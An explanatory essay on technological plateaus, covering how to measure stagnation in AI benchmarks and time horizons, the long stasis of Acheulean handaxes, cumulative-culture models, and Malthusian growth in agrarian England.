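# Technological Plateaus: Past Stagnation and Whether AI Progress Could Level Off

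## What is a technological plateau, and how can one be recognised?

A technological plateau is a long period in which a technology, a society or the world as a whole gains little new capability. Archaeologists see one in the Stone Age, when toolmakers kept to much the same designs for hundreds of thousands of years. Historians disagree about whether the idea fits farming societies before the Industrial Revolution. Some economists see a milder plateau in rich countries since about 1970, and in the 2020s commentators have announced more than once that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) had stalled.

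These claims concern very different things, and part of the disagreement comes from the word "plateau". More exactly, a plateau is a long period in which a stated measure of technology hardly rises, compared with the period before it. Stagnation is a broader term for very slow or no growth, whether or not fast growth came first. A society that has never invented much is therefore stagnant but not on a plateau.

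### Measure, area and span

Anyone who claims a plateau has to say what they are measuring, because the conclusion can depend on the measure. Aviation appears to have plateaued when measured by speed, since airliners cruise about as fast as they did around 1960, but fuel burned per seat has fallen for decades.

A claim of a plateau also needs to specify whether it applies to a single technology, a field, a society or the whole world. Film cameras stopped improving once photography moved to digital sensors, but photography as a whole kept advancing. A society can also stagnate while its neighbours advance.

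A plateau also has to be long relative to the pace of progress before it. Max Roser's *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023) dates the first stone tools to about 3.4 million years ago and the control of fire to some 2.4 million years later. Agriculture, writing and the wheel came several thousand years apart. The moon landing came 66 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. A century without a major invention would have been normal for most of that record, but it would be astonishing now.

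### Level and growth rate

A measure can plateau in its growth rate while its level keeps rising. If an economy grows 2% a year for a century, a chart of its growth rate is a flat line, but the economy ends up more than seven times its starting size.

Slower growth is easily mistaken for a plateau. An economy that grows 3% a year expands nineteenfold in a century, compared with 2.7-fold at 1%. Falling from 3% to 1% is a serious loss, but the economy still grows every year. The same is true of AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index and found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. If growth returned to its earlier pace, many people would feel that progress had stalled, even though scores would be rising as fast as they did in 2023.

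### The shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year and plots as a straight line. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so its doubling time (the time the quantity takes to double) stays fixed. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme case in which the doubling time shrinks so fast that the quantity would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing slowed it.

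In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) sets out the equation that economists commonly use for this family. A quantity *A* grows at a speed of *k* × *A*^*r*, where *k* is a constant. The path is a straight line when *r* = 0, exponential when *r* = 1, and hyperbolic when *r* is above 1. Ord objects that the equation leaves out growth that eventually exceeds every exponential but never reaches infinity, such as growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on.

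The table follows four invented quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 50.

| Year | Straight line | Exponential | Super-exponential, never infinite | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 15 | 100 |
| 150 | 4 | 8 | 512 | no value: infinite at year 100 |

With rough data, an observer in year 50 would struggle to tell them apart. By year 99 the differences are enormous.

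Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to follow the last column to its end. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018), the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect machine intelligence to do so, and Ord doubts that even the people who build such models believe it. They expect some limit to take effect first.

The usual picture of growth that meets a limit is the S-curve, which starts almost flat, steepens, and then flattens again as it approaches a ceiling it never passes. The point where it stops steepening and begins to flatten is the inflection point, which lies at half the ceiling on the standard form, the logistic curve. The early part of an S-curve is very close to an exponential, so fast growth today is not evidence against a ceiling later. A plateau can also be temporary, since a new technology can start another curve from the level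 the old one reached.

### Measures of the past

Counting inventions is the most direct way to measure old technology, but someone has to choose which inventions to include and date each one, and the early dates are uncertain. The oldest evidence for stone tools on Our World in Data's timeline is a set of cut and percussion marks on two fossil bones from Ethiopia. The date for fire comes from burned bone and plant ash in a South African cave. These are the earliest secure trace of fire, but people may have used it earlier. A long gap between inventions may therefore be partly due to missing evidence.

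Archaeologists also measure the complexity of tools, for instance by counting the steps or parts a tool requires. But wood, hide and fibre mostly rot, unlike stone, so people could have grown much more skilled at working soft materials without leaving a sign of it.

Recognising a plateau requires looking at population and wages together. In a Malthusian economy, better technology mostly ends up supporting more people rather than making them richer, so wages can stay flat for centuries despite steady technical progress. Population is the better gauge in such an economy, and the economist Michael Kremer used it in a 1993 study of growth over the last million years. Population stops being a good gauge once people choose to have fewer children as they get richer, as they have in most of the world. Some of the most inventive countries, for example, now have shrinking populations.

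For modern economies, the standard measure is productivity, the output obtained from given amounts of labour, land and capital. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the contribution of growth in inputs from output growth. Any error in measuring output or capital therefore affects the result. World product, the total value of what all people produce in a year, covers more of history, but there is little evidence for it before about 1800. For the earliest periods, scholars often multiply a rough population figure by an assumed income close to subsistence. If income per head looks flat in such a series, that may only reflect the assumption.

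### Measures of AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually the percentage solved. If a model solves 98 problems out of 100, even a much more capable successor can solve at most two more, so the curve must flatten even if ability keeps improving. Developers then move to a harder test. Its scores cannot be compared with the old ones, so the long trend line breaks off, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) complained.

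Combining many benchmarks helps with this, but the result still depends on which benchmarks are included. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration on four measures, and one of them, based on WeirdML, showed a single straight trend instead. WeirdML is a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on work under those conditions.

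METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. This scale has no 100% mark, but it requires tasks that the best models fail, and METR ran short of them. From May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, wide enough to be consistent with either a plateau or a large improvement.

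The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

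Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It cannot reach zero, because no text is fully predictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, predicts that progress will appear to slow as models near that limit, even as each small reduction in loss brings a larger jump in ability. Loss also excludes any improvement made after pretraining, the first main stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Judged by loss alone, those years would look like a plateau, but the models improved a great deal through later training and step-by-step reasoning.

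### One chess record, several shapes

People still disagree about the shape of progress in computer chess, even though the field has decades of good data and an agreed measure, the Elo rating. The gap between two players' ratings determines their expected scores, so a player 100 points ahead should take 64% of the points in a match, with a draw counting as half a point.

In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten plotted the ratings of chess programs. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years from the 1980s. Computing power grew by about 60% a year over the same period, and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace, so exponential growth in the inputs produced only linear growth in skill. Felten concluded that if designing better machines is like chess in this respect, machines that design their successors will not cause an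 intelligence explosion.

Ord objects to calling such a record linear. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Every 400 points multiply strength by ten. Felten put the historical pace of chess programs at about 50 points a year, which means that strength grew by a third each year and doubled roughly every two and a half years. Suppose that a program starts level with a fixed opponent and improves at that pace:

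| Year | Rating lead | Strength relative to opponent | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the strength grows exponentially, and the share of points follows the upper half of an S-curve. Someone who looked only at the last column would report a plateau from about year 16.

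Felten had already met this objection from readers and answered it in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Exponentiating turns any straight line into an exponential, and taking logarithms reverses this, so the question is which scale is natural. Felten chose Elo because chess officials did, and because the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of player evenly, 200 points apart. That is a fair guide to how people talk about chess skill, but it seems a poor guide to how fast machines will get better at designing machines. Felten's gap between input and output remains on Ord's scale, where strength grows tenfold in eight years while computing power grows about 43-fold. But the square of strength would grow a hundredfold, faster than computing power, and nothing in the chess record rules that scale out.

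Chess programs face a limit whether progress is measured by rating or by strength, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten showed how this caps the rating. A program that errs on 1% of its moves, in games of fifty moves, plays roughly half its games without a mistake. In those games it does as well as a perfect opponent, so it scores at least a quarter of all the points and is rated no more than about 200 points lower. Ken Regan's research on error rates suggested that perfect play lies near 3600. Felten placed the leading program Stockfish at about 3400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3500, and expected progress to flatten within a few years on either scale. The best programs now draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers start them from positions that favour one side.

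Even this ceiling disappears when progress is measured on some other scales. The number of moves a program makes between errors can rise from a hundred to a thousand to a million while its rating gains only the last few points towards 3600. Ord makes the more general point that the average time between failures can go to infinity as the share of right answers reaches 100%.

In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten imagines an AI whose error rate on some task falls exponentially, year after year. The AI adds no value until it passes human accuracy, because people do the job better. Its value then jumps, but soon flattens because few errors remain to remove. The engineers who built the system would see decades of steady progress, while its buyers would see two plateaus separated by a short rise in value. A claim that a technology is levelling off therefore needs to specify what is being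 measured.

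## Did technology stand still in the Stone Age?

The longest proposed plateau is that of the handaxe, a block or large flake of stone chipped on both faces, around one long axis, to leave a cutting edge. Outlines range from pointed to oval to almost round, and many are 12 to 15 centimetres long. Archaeologists call the tradition the Acheulean, after Saint-Acheul in France, where they first identified it. Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016), in *The acheulean handaxe*, put the number of known specimens at several hundred thousand, from Africa, Europe and Asia as far east as China. They date the oldest to about 1.76 million years ago and the youngest to between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, a span of roughly 100,000 generations. The makers were earlier human species, chiefly *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*.

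The basic plan of the tool hardly changed in all that time, but work in other materials did. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, lists systematic bone toolmaking by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago, and wooden spears, digging sticks and structures by 400,000 years ago. At most, then, stone toolmaking stood still. Some archaeologists doubt even that. Corbey and colleagues cite one who regards the handaxe as an artificial category of tools that merely look alike. If so, part of the sameness comes from how archaeologists sort their finds.

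### Inventions that came and went

Some Acheulean toolmakers used methods that became common only hundreds of thousands of years later. One method was to prepare the core, the stone from which flakes are struck, by shaping the whole stone first so that one final blow detached a flake of a planned form. Li, Kuman and colleagues (2017), in *The Victoria West*, scanned 30 such cores from Canteen Kopje in South Africa, which they estimate are 0.8 to 1.1 million years old. The average core has about 24 scars from shaping, and the toolmakers nearly always struck the final blow from the same side, which suggests that they learned the method from one another. Levallois, a similar technique, became widespread only some 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. Blades, or long narrow flakes, appear in Kenya about 500,000 years ago, and stone points from South Africa suggest that people there were already fixing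 stone tips to shafts during the Acheulean.

These advanced techniques did not start a lasting trend. According to Hopkinson, Nowell and White (2013), in *Life Histories, Metapopulation Ecology, and Innovation in the Acheulian*, they do not form continuous traditions in Africa, even within one locality. Victoria West cores appeared near Casablanca about 430,000 years ago, long after those in South Africa and as part of a different sequence. Gaps in the evidence may make some techniques look shorter-lived than they were.

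The simplest skills do seem to have survived. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined the dated African sites of the Oldowan, the simpler flaking tradition that preceded the handaxe. They found no gap long enough to suggest that people had lost the ability to make stone tools. Researchers still need to explain why elaborate techniques disappeared when basic ones did not.

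### Did handaxes get better?

Handaxe makers probably became more skilled during the first half of the Acheulean, then stopped improving. *The influence of cognitive evolution on handaxe making skill in the Acheulean* (Muller, Shipton and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,108 three-dimensional scans of handaxes from 12 sites in eastern Africa and the southern Levant. The study measured how well the makers had thinned, shaped and sharpened each piece. Skill rose until about one million years ago, when the best pieces begin to appear, and then plateaued for some 700,000 years. Any growth in brain size or dexterity during that time made no noticeable difference. But the sample averages only about one site for every 125,000 years, so it could easily miss shorter rises and falls in skill.

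Britain seems to have followed a different timetable. Archaeology's *Could Toolmaking Abilities Be Linked to Speech?* describes a study by Ceri Shipton and colleagues, who found that handaxes there were thick before about 560,000 years ago and thin and symmetrical after 480,000. *The earliest elephant-bone tool from Europe* (Parfitt and Bello, 2026) describes how knappers at Boxgrove in Sussex, a site from the later period, switched early in the work from stone hammers to softer ones of antler and bone. Modern learners easily grasp the idea of a symmetrical handaxe but struggle to make one even after 90 hours of training. Shipton's team suggests that the improvement could reflect evolving physical control of speech. Yet knappers farther south had reached their best level half a million years earlier, so a skilled population or a better method may instead have arrived in Britain late.

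Short-term variation makes any such trend hard to establish. In *Random walks in handaxe knapping before 1.2 million years ago*, Méndez-Quintas, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared 64 handaxes, all more than 1.2 million years old, from three layers at Atebella II and Simbiro III, two sites 3.5 kilometres apart at Melka Kunture in Ethiopia. They counted flake scars, measured symmetry and mapped each complete outline with 28 points.

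| | Atebella II | Simbiro III, Level B | Simbiro III, Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handaxes | 18 | 33 | 13 |
| Main stone | Coarse volcanic rock | Coarse volcanic rock | Obsidian |
| Average flake scars | 43 | 16 | 39 |
| Main type of hammer | Soft | Hard | Hard |

Level C lies beneath Level B, so at Simbiro the more heavily worked handaxes are the older ones. Despite its title, the study doesn't test whether the variation was random. Méndez-Quintas and colleagues attribute the variation to the stone people chose and the tasks they did at each site. Three layers from one district cannot rule out slow improvement over half a million years, but they do show how easily someone comparing one early site with one late site could mistake a local habit for progress.

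### When did knowledge start to accumulate?

Cumulative culture is the build-up of improvements over generations, until people rely on techniques that nobody could have invented alone in a lifetime. To date its origin, Paige and Perreault counted the steps in stone toolmaking across the whole record (*3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, 2024). They used the tools of nonhuman primates, the work of inexperienced human knappers, and experiments in random flaking as a baseline for what toolmakers can achieve without cumulative culture.

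Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives a baseline of one to six steps for making a stone tool without cumulative culture. Tools from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago fall within that range. From then until about 600,000 years ago, toolmaking took four to seven steps, barely above the baseline. After that, it took five to 18 steps. The minimum hardly changed, so people kept making simple tools while adding much more elaborate ones. Paige and Perreault conclude that humans relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago.

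The true date could be earlier, since ropes, nets and wooden structures rarely survive, as the anthropologist Alex Mesoudi noted in Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. A tool within the baseline is also weak evidence that its maker worked it out alone, because people can learn a five-step method from their elders even if a clever novice could discover it.

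The step counts and the handaxe scans are consistent if they measure different things. Skill in making handaxes had already levelled off when other kinds of stoneworking began to grow more complex.

### Why did so little build up?

The traditional explanation is that earlier humans lacked the mental capacity to invent much. Hopkinson, Nowell and White object that the short-lived techniques show plenty of invention. Premo and Kuhn (2010), in *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity*, add that early humans adapted to new climates and to stones with very different properties. But both objections concern the ability to invent, not the ability to learn difficult techniques from one another. If early humans were poor at such learning, their inventions would also have appeared and soon vanished.

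Corbey and colleagues suspect that genes partly controlled the form of the handaxe, much as they control the nests of some birds. Long-tailed tits, for example, build domed nests from thousands of pieces of lichen, moss and spiderweb, apparently with little or no learning from other birds. One of the authors' main arguments is that handaxes in one large sample varied less in size than copying errors would predict. In experiments, people's copies of an object typically deviate from the original by 3% to 5%, and the errors compound as others copy the copies. One could reply that badly proportioned handaxes cut poorly, so makers kept correcting them. Corbey and colleagues answer that errors would build up however closely form was tied to function, but that seems too strong, since regular correction would stop the errors from compounding.

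Premo and Kuhn explored a demographic explanation, in which small groups kept dying out. They simulated a 10 × 10 grid with a group of 25 people in each cell. Each person has one cultural trait, a whole number with no effect on survival. Every generation goes through four steps:

1. Each group dies out with a fixed probability, and half of a neighbouring group moves into each empty cell.
2. Twenty-five newcomers appear in every group.
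3. Each newcomer copies a randomly chosen older member of the group. Occasionally the copy is off by one, up or down.
4. The older generation dies.

Premo and Kuhn started everyone with a trait value of zero and ran the simulation for 100,000 generations, with 20 populations for each combination of settings. They recorded how far the most common trait in any group had moved from zero. The more often groups died out, the less change accumulated and the more alike the groups stayed, because each extinction replaced one group's traits with a neighbour's and wiped out differences before they could grow. At the highest extinction rate, 10% per generation, a group lasted ten generations on average. At that rate, when copying errors were rare, change was about as slow as in a population without extinctions whose members always copied the majority.

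Nobody knows whether real groups died out that often. The simulated groups exchange members or ideas only by resettling empty cells, and Premo and Kuhn suspect that enough contact could reverse the result. The rate of copying errors also had a strong effect, so cognitive differences could also have mattered. Because the trait is neutral, the simulation explains why styles stayed alike better than it explains why useful techniques disappeared.

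Hopkinson, Nowell and White extend the idea to useful techniques. An invention survives only if it reaches another band before its own band dies out, which is less likely when bands are small and far apart. They also argue that earlier humans had shorter childhoods and adolescences, which left less time to learn and experiment. Brains grew from about 300,000 years ago, which they take as a sign of larger groups, and people in Europe began carrying stone over longer distances. Prepared cores became widespread in the same era. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has also stressed that difficult skills survive only where the young can apprentice with skilled adults.

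Finkel and Barkai (2018), in *The Acheulean Handaxe Technological Persistence*, see the lack of change as an advantage. Groups depended on large mammals for food and on handaxes to cut up the carcasses, so copying the majority was safe and became a social norm. Wear on the Boxgrove handaxes, which points almost entirely to butchery, fits this account. Hopkinson, Nowell and White object to this kind of explanation because usefulness cannot explain why prepared cores took so long to spread if they were better, or why they eventually spread if they were not. One possible answer is that prepared flakes became more useful once hafting was common.

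### Tasmania and the loss of skills

A small population might also lose skills without any group dying out. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had a much simpler toolkit than mainlanders and lacked bone tools, boomerangs and hafted stone tools. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older layers on the island, so Tasmanians had evidently stopped making them. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that isolation had caused the loss.

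In Henrich's model, each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount *α*, but results vary by an amount *β*, so a few learners surpass their teacher. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A larger population has a better chance of producing an exceptional learner, whom the next generation then copies. Average skill declines if *N* is below e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). When *α* is five times *β*, that threshold is about 83 people. For a harder skill, with *α* ten times *β*, it is about 12,400. A population that shrinks or becomes isolated would therefore lose its hardest skills and keep the easy ones, much as basic flaking outlived prepared cores.

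Critics dispute both the model and the Tasmanian example. Corbey and colleagues cite work showing that the standard model of this kind links population size to complexity only under implausible conditions. They also cite several studies of recent hunter-gatherers that found no effect of population size on tool complexity. Tasmania is a single case, and some archaeologists argue that its people gave up tools they no longer needed as climate and food sources changed. The model shows how such a loss could happen, but the evidence that it happened that way in Tasmania is weak.

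### What would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations predict different patterns, although several causes may have worked together.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Limited cognition | Complexity rises with the arrival of a new species or larger brains, wherever they appear |
| Partly genetic form | Designs follow ancestry, even between populations that had long lost contact |
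| Small or short-lived groups | Techniques last longer where groups were larger or closer together, whatever the species |
| Short childhoods | Techniques spread after fossil teeth begin to show slower growth |
| Useful conservatism | Handaxes persist where people ate very large animals and disappear when the animals do |

Archaeologists can rarely make these comparisons, because ancient DNA seldom survives and researchers can only guess at group sizes. For now, Muller and colleagues' results suggest that biology mattered for handaxes mainly before one million years ago. The repeated loss of later techniques seems easier to explain with small, scattered groups than with biology, though larger brains may have contributed to the rise in complexity after 600,000 years ago.

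### Which causes could return?

The death of a band of 25 people cannot erase much from a literate society of millions. But *N* in Henrich's model is the number of people who learn a particular skill, and only a few people learn some modern skills. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the country's nuclear weapons programme had lost the knowledge of how to make a material code-named Fogbank. The programme had kept few records, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Such losses affect single techniques, which a rich society can usually recover.

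Conservatism could return more easily, since a whole connected society can come to depend on one design that works well enough. Close connection may also reduce the variety from which better designs come. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and computer-controlled learners build virtual artefacts. Groups produced the most complex innovations when they were large but only partially connected, probably because people who can all see the current best design tend to copy it and stop developing their own. A computer task is only weak evidence about how whole societies behave over centuries.

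## Was the agricultural era stagnant?

Living in small, scattered groups may have slowed progress in the Stone Age, and farming removed that obstacle. In *A Farewell to Alms*, the economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) estimates that world population grew from about 7 million in 10,000 BC, shortly before the first farms, to 770 million in 1750. Some writers still treat the whole period as stagnant. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, the economist Brad DeLong disagrees with Steven Landsburg, who wrote in 2007 that modern humans emerged about 100,000 years ago and that "nothing happened" for the next 99,800 years or so.

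Calling the agricultural era stagnant conflates the claim that living standards did not rise between the first farms and about 1800 with the claim that technology did not improve. In a Malthusian economy, technology can improve without living standards rising.

### Were people in 1800 better off?

Clark argues that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC. England has the best records, with wages and prices going back to 1209. In 39 of the 60 decades between 1200 and 1800, a farm worker's daily wage bought more than it did in 1800. For other societies, Clark calculated how much wheat an unskilled labourer's wages could buy.

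| Place and period | Pounds of wheat a day's wage would buy |
|---|---|
| Babylonia, 1800–1600 BC (farm work) | 15 |
| Athens, 408 BC | 30 |
| Roman Egypt, about AD 250 (farm work) | 8 |
| Amsterdam, 1780–1800 | 21 |
| England, 1780–1800 (farm work) | 11 |
| Milan, 1780–1800 | 5.6 |
| Kyoto, 1791–1800 (converted from rice) | 4.5 |

Wheat is a crude measure, since workers look richer wherever grain is cheap, as it was in Poland. Clark also compared diets. In the 1790s, English farm labourers' families ate about 1,500 kilocalories per person per day, while the median among modern foragers and simple farmers was 2,340. But the English surveys covered some of the country's poorer families, and modern foragers may eat differently from ancient ones.

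Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, objects that wages can stay flat while average income rises, because landowners and townspeople may take the gains. Even cautious estimates put Roman income per head at more than twice subsistence, and English income per head in 1688 was about three and a half times subsistence. Persson adds that growing towns indicate more productive farms, because farmers have to feed the townspeople. In one example, the urban share of the population rises from 5% to 20% while townspeople get richer relative to farmers, which requires output per farm worker to more than triple.

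These are good arguments against the idea that everyone lived on the edge of starvation, which Clark doesn't hold, but they are weaker against the claim that incomes had no upward trend. In Persson's own account, European incomes fell after the Roman empire broke up and probably did not recover until the end of the Middle Ages. A more basic problem is the lack of data. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books considered Clark's graph of income since 1000 BC largely made up, because only a few crude estimates exist for ancient times.

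DeLong rejects the idea that nothing happened but accepts most of Clark's claim about living standards. In *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, DeLong writes that a typical person in 1500, or even 1875, had much the same necessities and simple conveniences as one in 3000 BC, although elites lived more and more comfortably.

### How technology can improve without making people richer

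Thomas Malthus gave the standard explanation in 1798. Economists now often write it as a labour demand curve, which gives the wage that employers will pay for each possible number of workers:

W = (1 − α)A(Z/L)^α

- *W* is the real wage, meaning the goods that a day's pay will buy.
- *A* is productivity.
- *Z* is the amount of land, which is fixed.
- *L* is the number of workers.
- *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly output depends on land. When the workforce grows by 1%, the wage falls by about *α*%.
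- 1 − *α* is the share of output that goes to workers. Landowners get the rest.

The formula assumes that total output is *A* × *Z*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*) and that competition makes employers pay what one more worker would add to output. An extra worker adds less when more people already share the same land.

Suppose that *α* is 0.5 and a better plough raises productivity by 10%:

1. Wages rise by 10%, because the same workers on the same land now produce more.
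2. People marry earlier and more of their children survive, so the population grows.
3. More workers share the land, and wages start to fall.
4. Growth stops when wages are back at the level where births equal deaths. To cancel a 10% gain, the square root of the workforce has to rise by 10%, so the workforce itself has to rise by 21%, since 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

| Stage | Productivity | Workers | Wage | Total output |
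|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plough | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Just after | 110 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Part of the way back | 110 | 110 | 105 | 115 |
| At the end | 110 | 121 | 100 | 121 |

The economy ends up 21% larger, but no worker is better off. Rents also rise by 21%, which helps explain how elites could prosper while labourers did not. By contrast, if a plague kills a third of the workers, wages rise by 22%, even though nobody has invented anything.

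DeLong applies the same arithmetic to the period before 1500. If technology improved by about 5% a century, population growth of 10% a century was enough to cancel the gain. DeLong thinks growth of roughly that size was almost inescapable, because a couple with no surviving son faced something close to social death in old age.

In the example, progress stops after a single invention. Persson and the economist Peter Skott worked out that if technology keeps improving, population keeps growing but never quite catches up, and wages settle permanently above their old level. Faster progress supports a higher wage, but the wage rises only while progress is speeding up or the economy is still adjusting. A Malthusian economy can therefore be fairly prosperous without getting steadily richer.

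### How much did technology improve?

Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, lists some inventions made between the first farms and the steam engine: metalworking, pottery, glass-blowing, the loom and the spinning wheel, the plough, wagons, watermills and windmills, gears and pulleys, writing, printing, cannons, corporations and credit. These inventions refute the claim that technology stood still, but a list can't measure how fast it advanced.

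DeLong's estimate uses an index of useful ideas, calculated by multiplying the world's average income per head by the square root of its population. This follows from rearranging the wage formula, which makes productivity proportional to *W* × *L*^*α*. When *α* is 0.5, that is the wage times the square root of the number of workers. DeLong uses income per head instead of the wage and does not insist on the square root.

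| Period | Growth of the index per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8000–3000 BC | 0.005% | 14,000 years |
| 3000–1000 BC | 0.030% | 2,300 years |
| 1000 BC–AD 150 | 0.060% | 1,200 years |
| 150–800 | 0.007% | 9,900 years |
| 800–1500 | 0.056% | 1,200 years |
| 1500–1770 | 0.17% | 410 years |
| 1770–1870 | 0.33% | 210 years |
| Since 1870 | at least 2.1% | 33 years |

On this index, technology improved about sevenfold between 8000 BC and 1500. DeLong calls the figures guesses, and they are inconsistent. The lecture notes in DeLong (2026), *Econ 210a: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, put progress before 800 at less than 3% a century, but the rate in the table for 1000 BC to AD 150 works out at 6% a century. The notes also give technology growth of 80% in the century after 1775, about twice the rate in the table.

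The choice of *α* matters at least as much. Clark also infers technology from population, but with an exponent of a quarter, roughly the share of income that went to landowners. By this method, world technology improved by only 24% between AD 1 and 1750. With a square root, the same population figures would give 60%. Population grew 110-fold between 10,000 BC and 1750, which implies a threefold improvement in technology with the quarter power and a tenfold one with the square root. Clark and DeLong agree that technology advanced very slowly but disagree about the rate.

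Crawford argues that progress was already speeding up long before steam power. English farms had been improving for at least a century before the Industrial Revolution, and London had been attracting workers since the mid-1500s. London grew on foreign trade, which relied on earlier advances in ships and navigation. A scientific culture was well under way in Europe by 1600, helped by the printing press of the 1400s.

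Crawford's account of the threshing machine shows why progress was slow at first. People had used watermills to power other machines since antiquity, and English royal documents mention the idea of a threshing machine in 1636. But threshing, which breaks wheat grains out of their husks, needs some delicacy, and early machines bruised the grain or broke down. Builders had no machine tools, and wood was too soft for precise parts. An inventor in the 1300s would also have had no newspapers to advertise in, no patent office and no easy way to raise money. Working machines appeared only in the late 1700s, and farmers adopted them widely once machine shops and railways existed.

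The case is persuasive about why one invention has to wait for others. Crawford's broader evidence, the rise in total world product, is weaker for early periods because the income figures for those periods are mostly assumptions.

### England since 1250

England has good enough records for a closer test. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity in each decade from 1250 to the 1860s. They started from the real wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population. Both the wages and the population trend before 1540 come from Clark, who estimated the latter from village and manor records.

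To separate productivity from population, Bouscasse and colleagues needed to know how far wages fall when the workforce grows. This is usually hard to measure, because wages also affect population. The Black Death of 1348 made it possible, because changes in wages did not cause the plague, which they estimate cut England's population by 32%. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 had capped wages. Wages rose by about 0.7% for every 1% fall in population, so *α* is 0.70 in the simple formula.

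With that number, they could calculate how much of each wage change came from population and count the rest as productivity. Their full model adds capital, such as buildings and tools, and lets population respond to income. Land's exponent in that model is 0.54, because capital now accounts for some of the effect, but a given change in population still changes wages just as much.

| Version of the model | 1250–1590 | 1600–1800 | 1810–1860 |
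|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital and changing population | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Preferred version, in which land also becomes less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

*Average productivity growth per decade; the periods differ slightly between versions.*

All three versions show no growth before 1600. They differ most over the Industrial Revolution because of coal. In 1560 most energy in England and Wales came from animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which need land. By 1850 coal supplied 92% of energy. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's exponent fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860, so population growth pushed wages down less. They class this as structural change and leave it out of the 5%. But the steam engine was an invention, so the 16% is more relevant under a broader definition of technology.

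The date when growth began is less certain than the growth rates suggest. In the simplest version, the probability that it began before 1640 is only 59%, rising to 73% for 1680. The fuller versions support 1600 more clearly. Possible causes from around that time include Henry VIII's seizure of monastic land, the spread of printing and literacy, and overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670.

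### Why 1630 looked like 1300

The case for zero growth before 1600 does not depend on the exact value of *α*. From 1300 to 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population, and real wages rose substantially. From 1450 to 1600, the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, population and wages were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If *W*, *L* and *Z* are the same at two dates, then *A* must be the same too, whatever *α* is. If productivity had risen by 20% in between, the same number of workers would have earned about 20% more.

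Steinsson describes this as moving up and down a fixed curve. After 1600 the curve began to shift, and the country had more people and higher wages at the same time.

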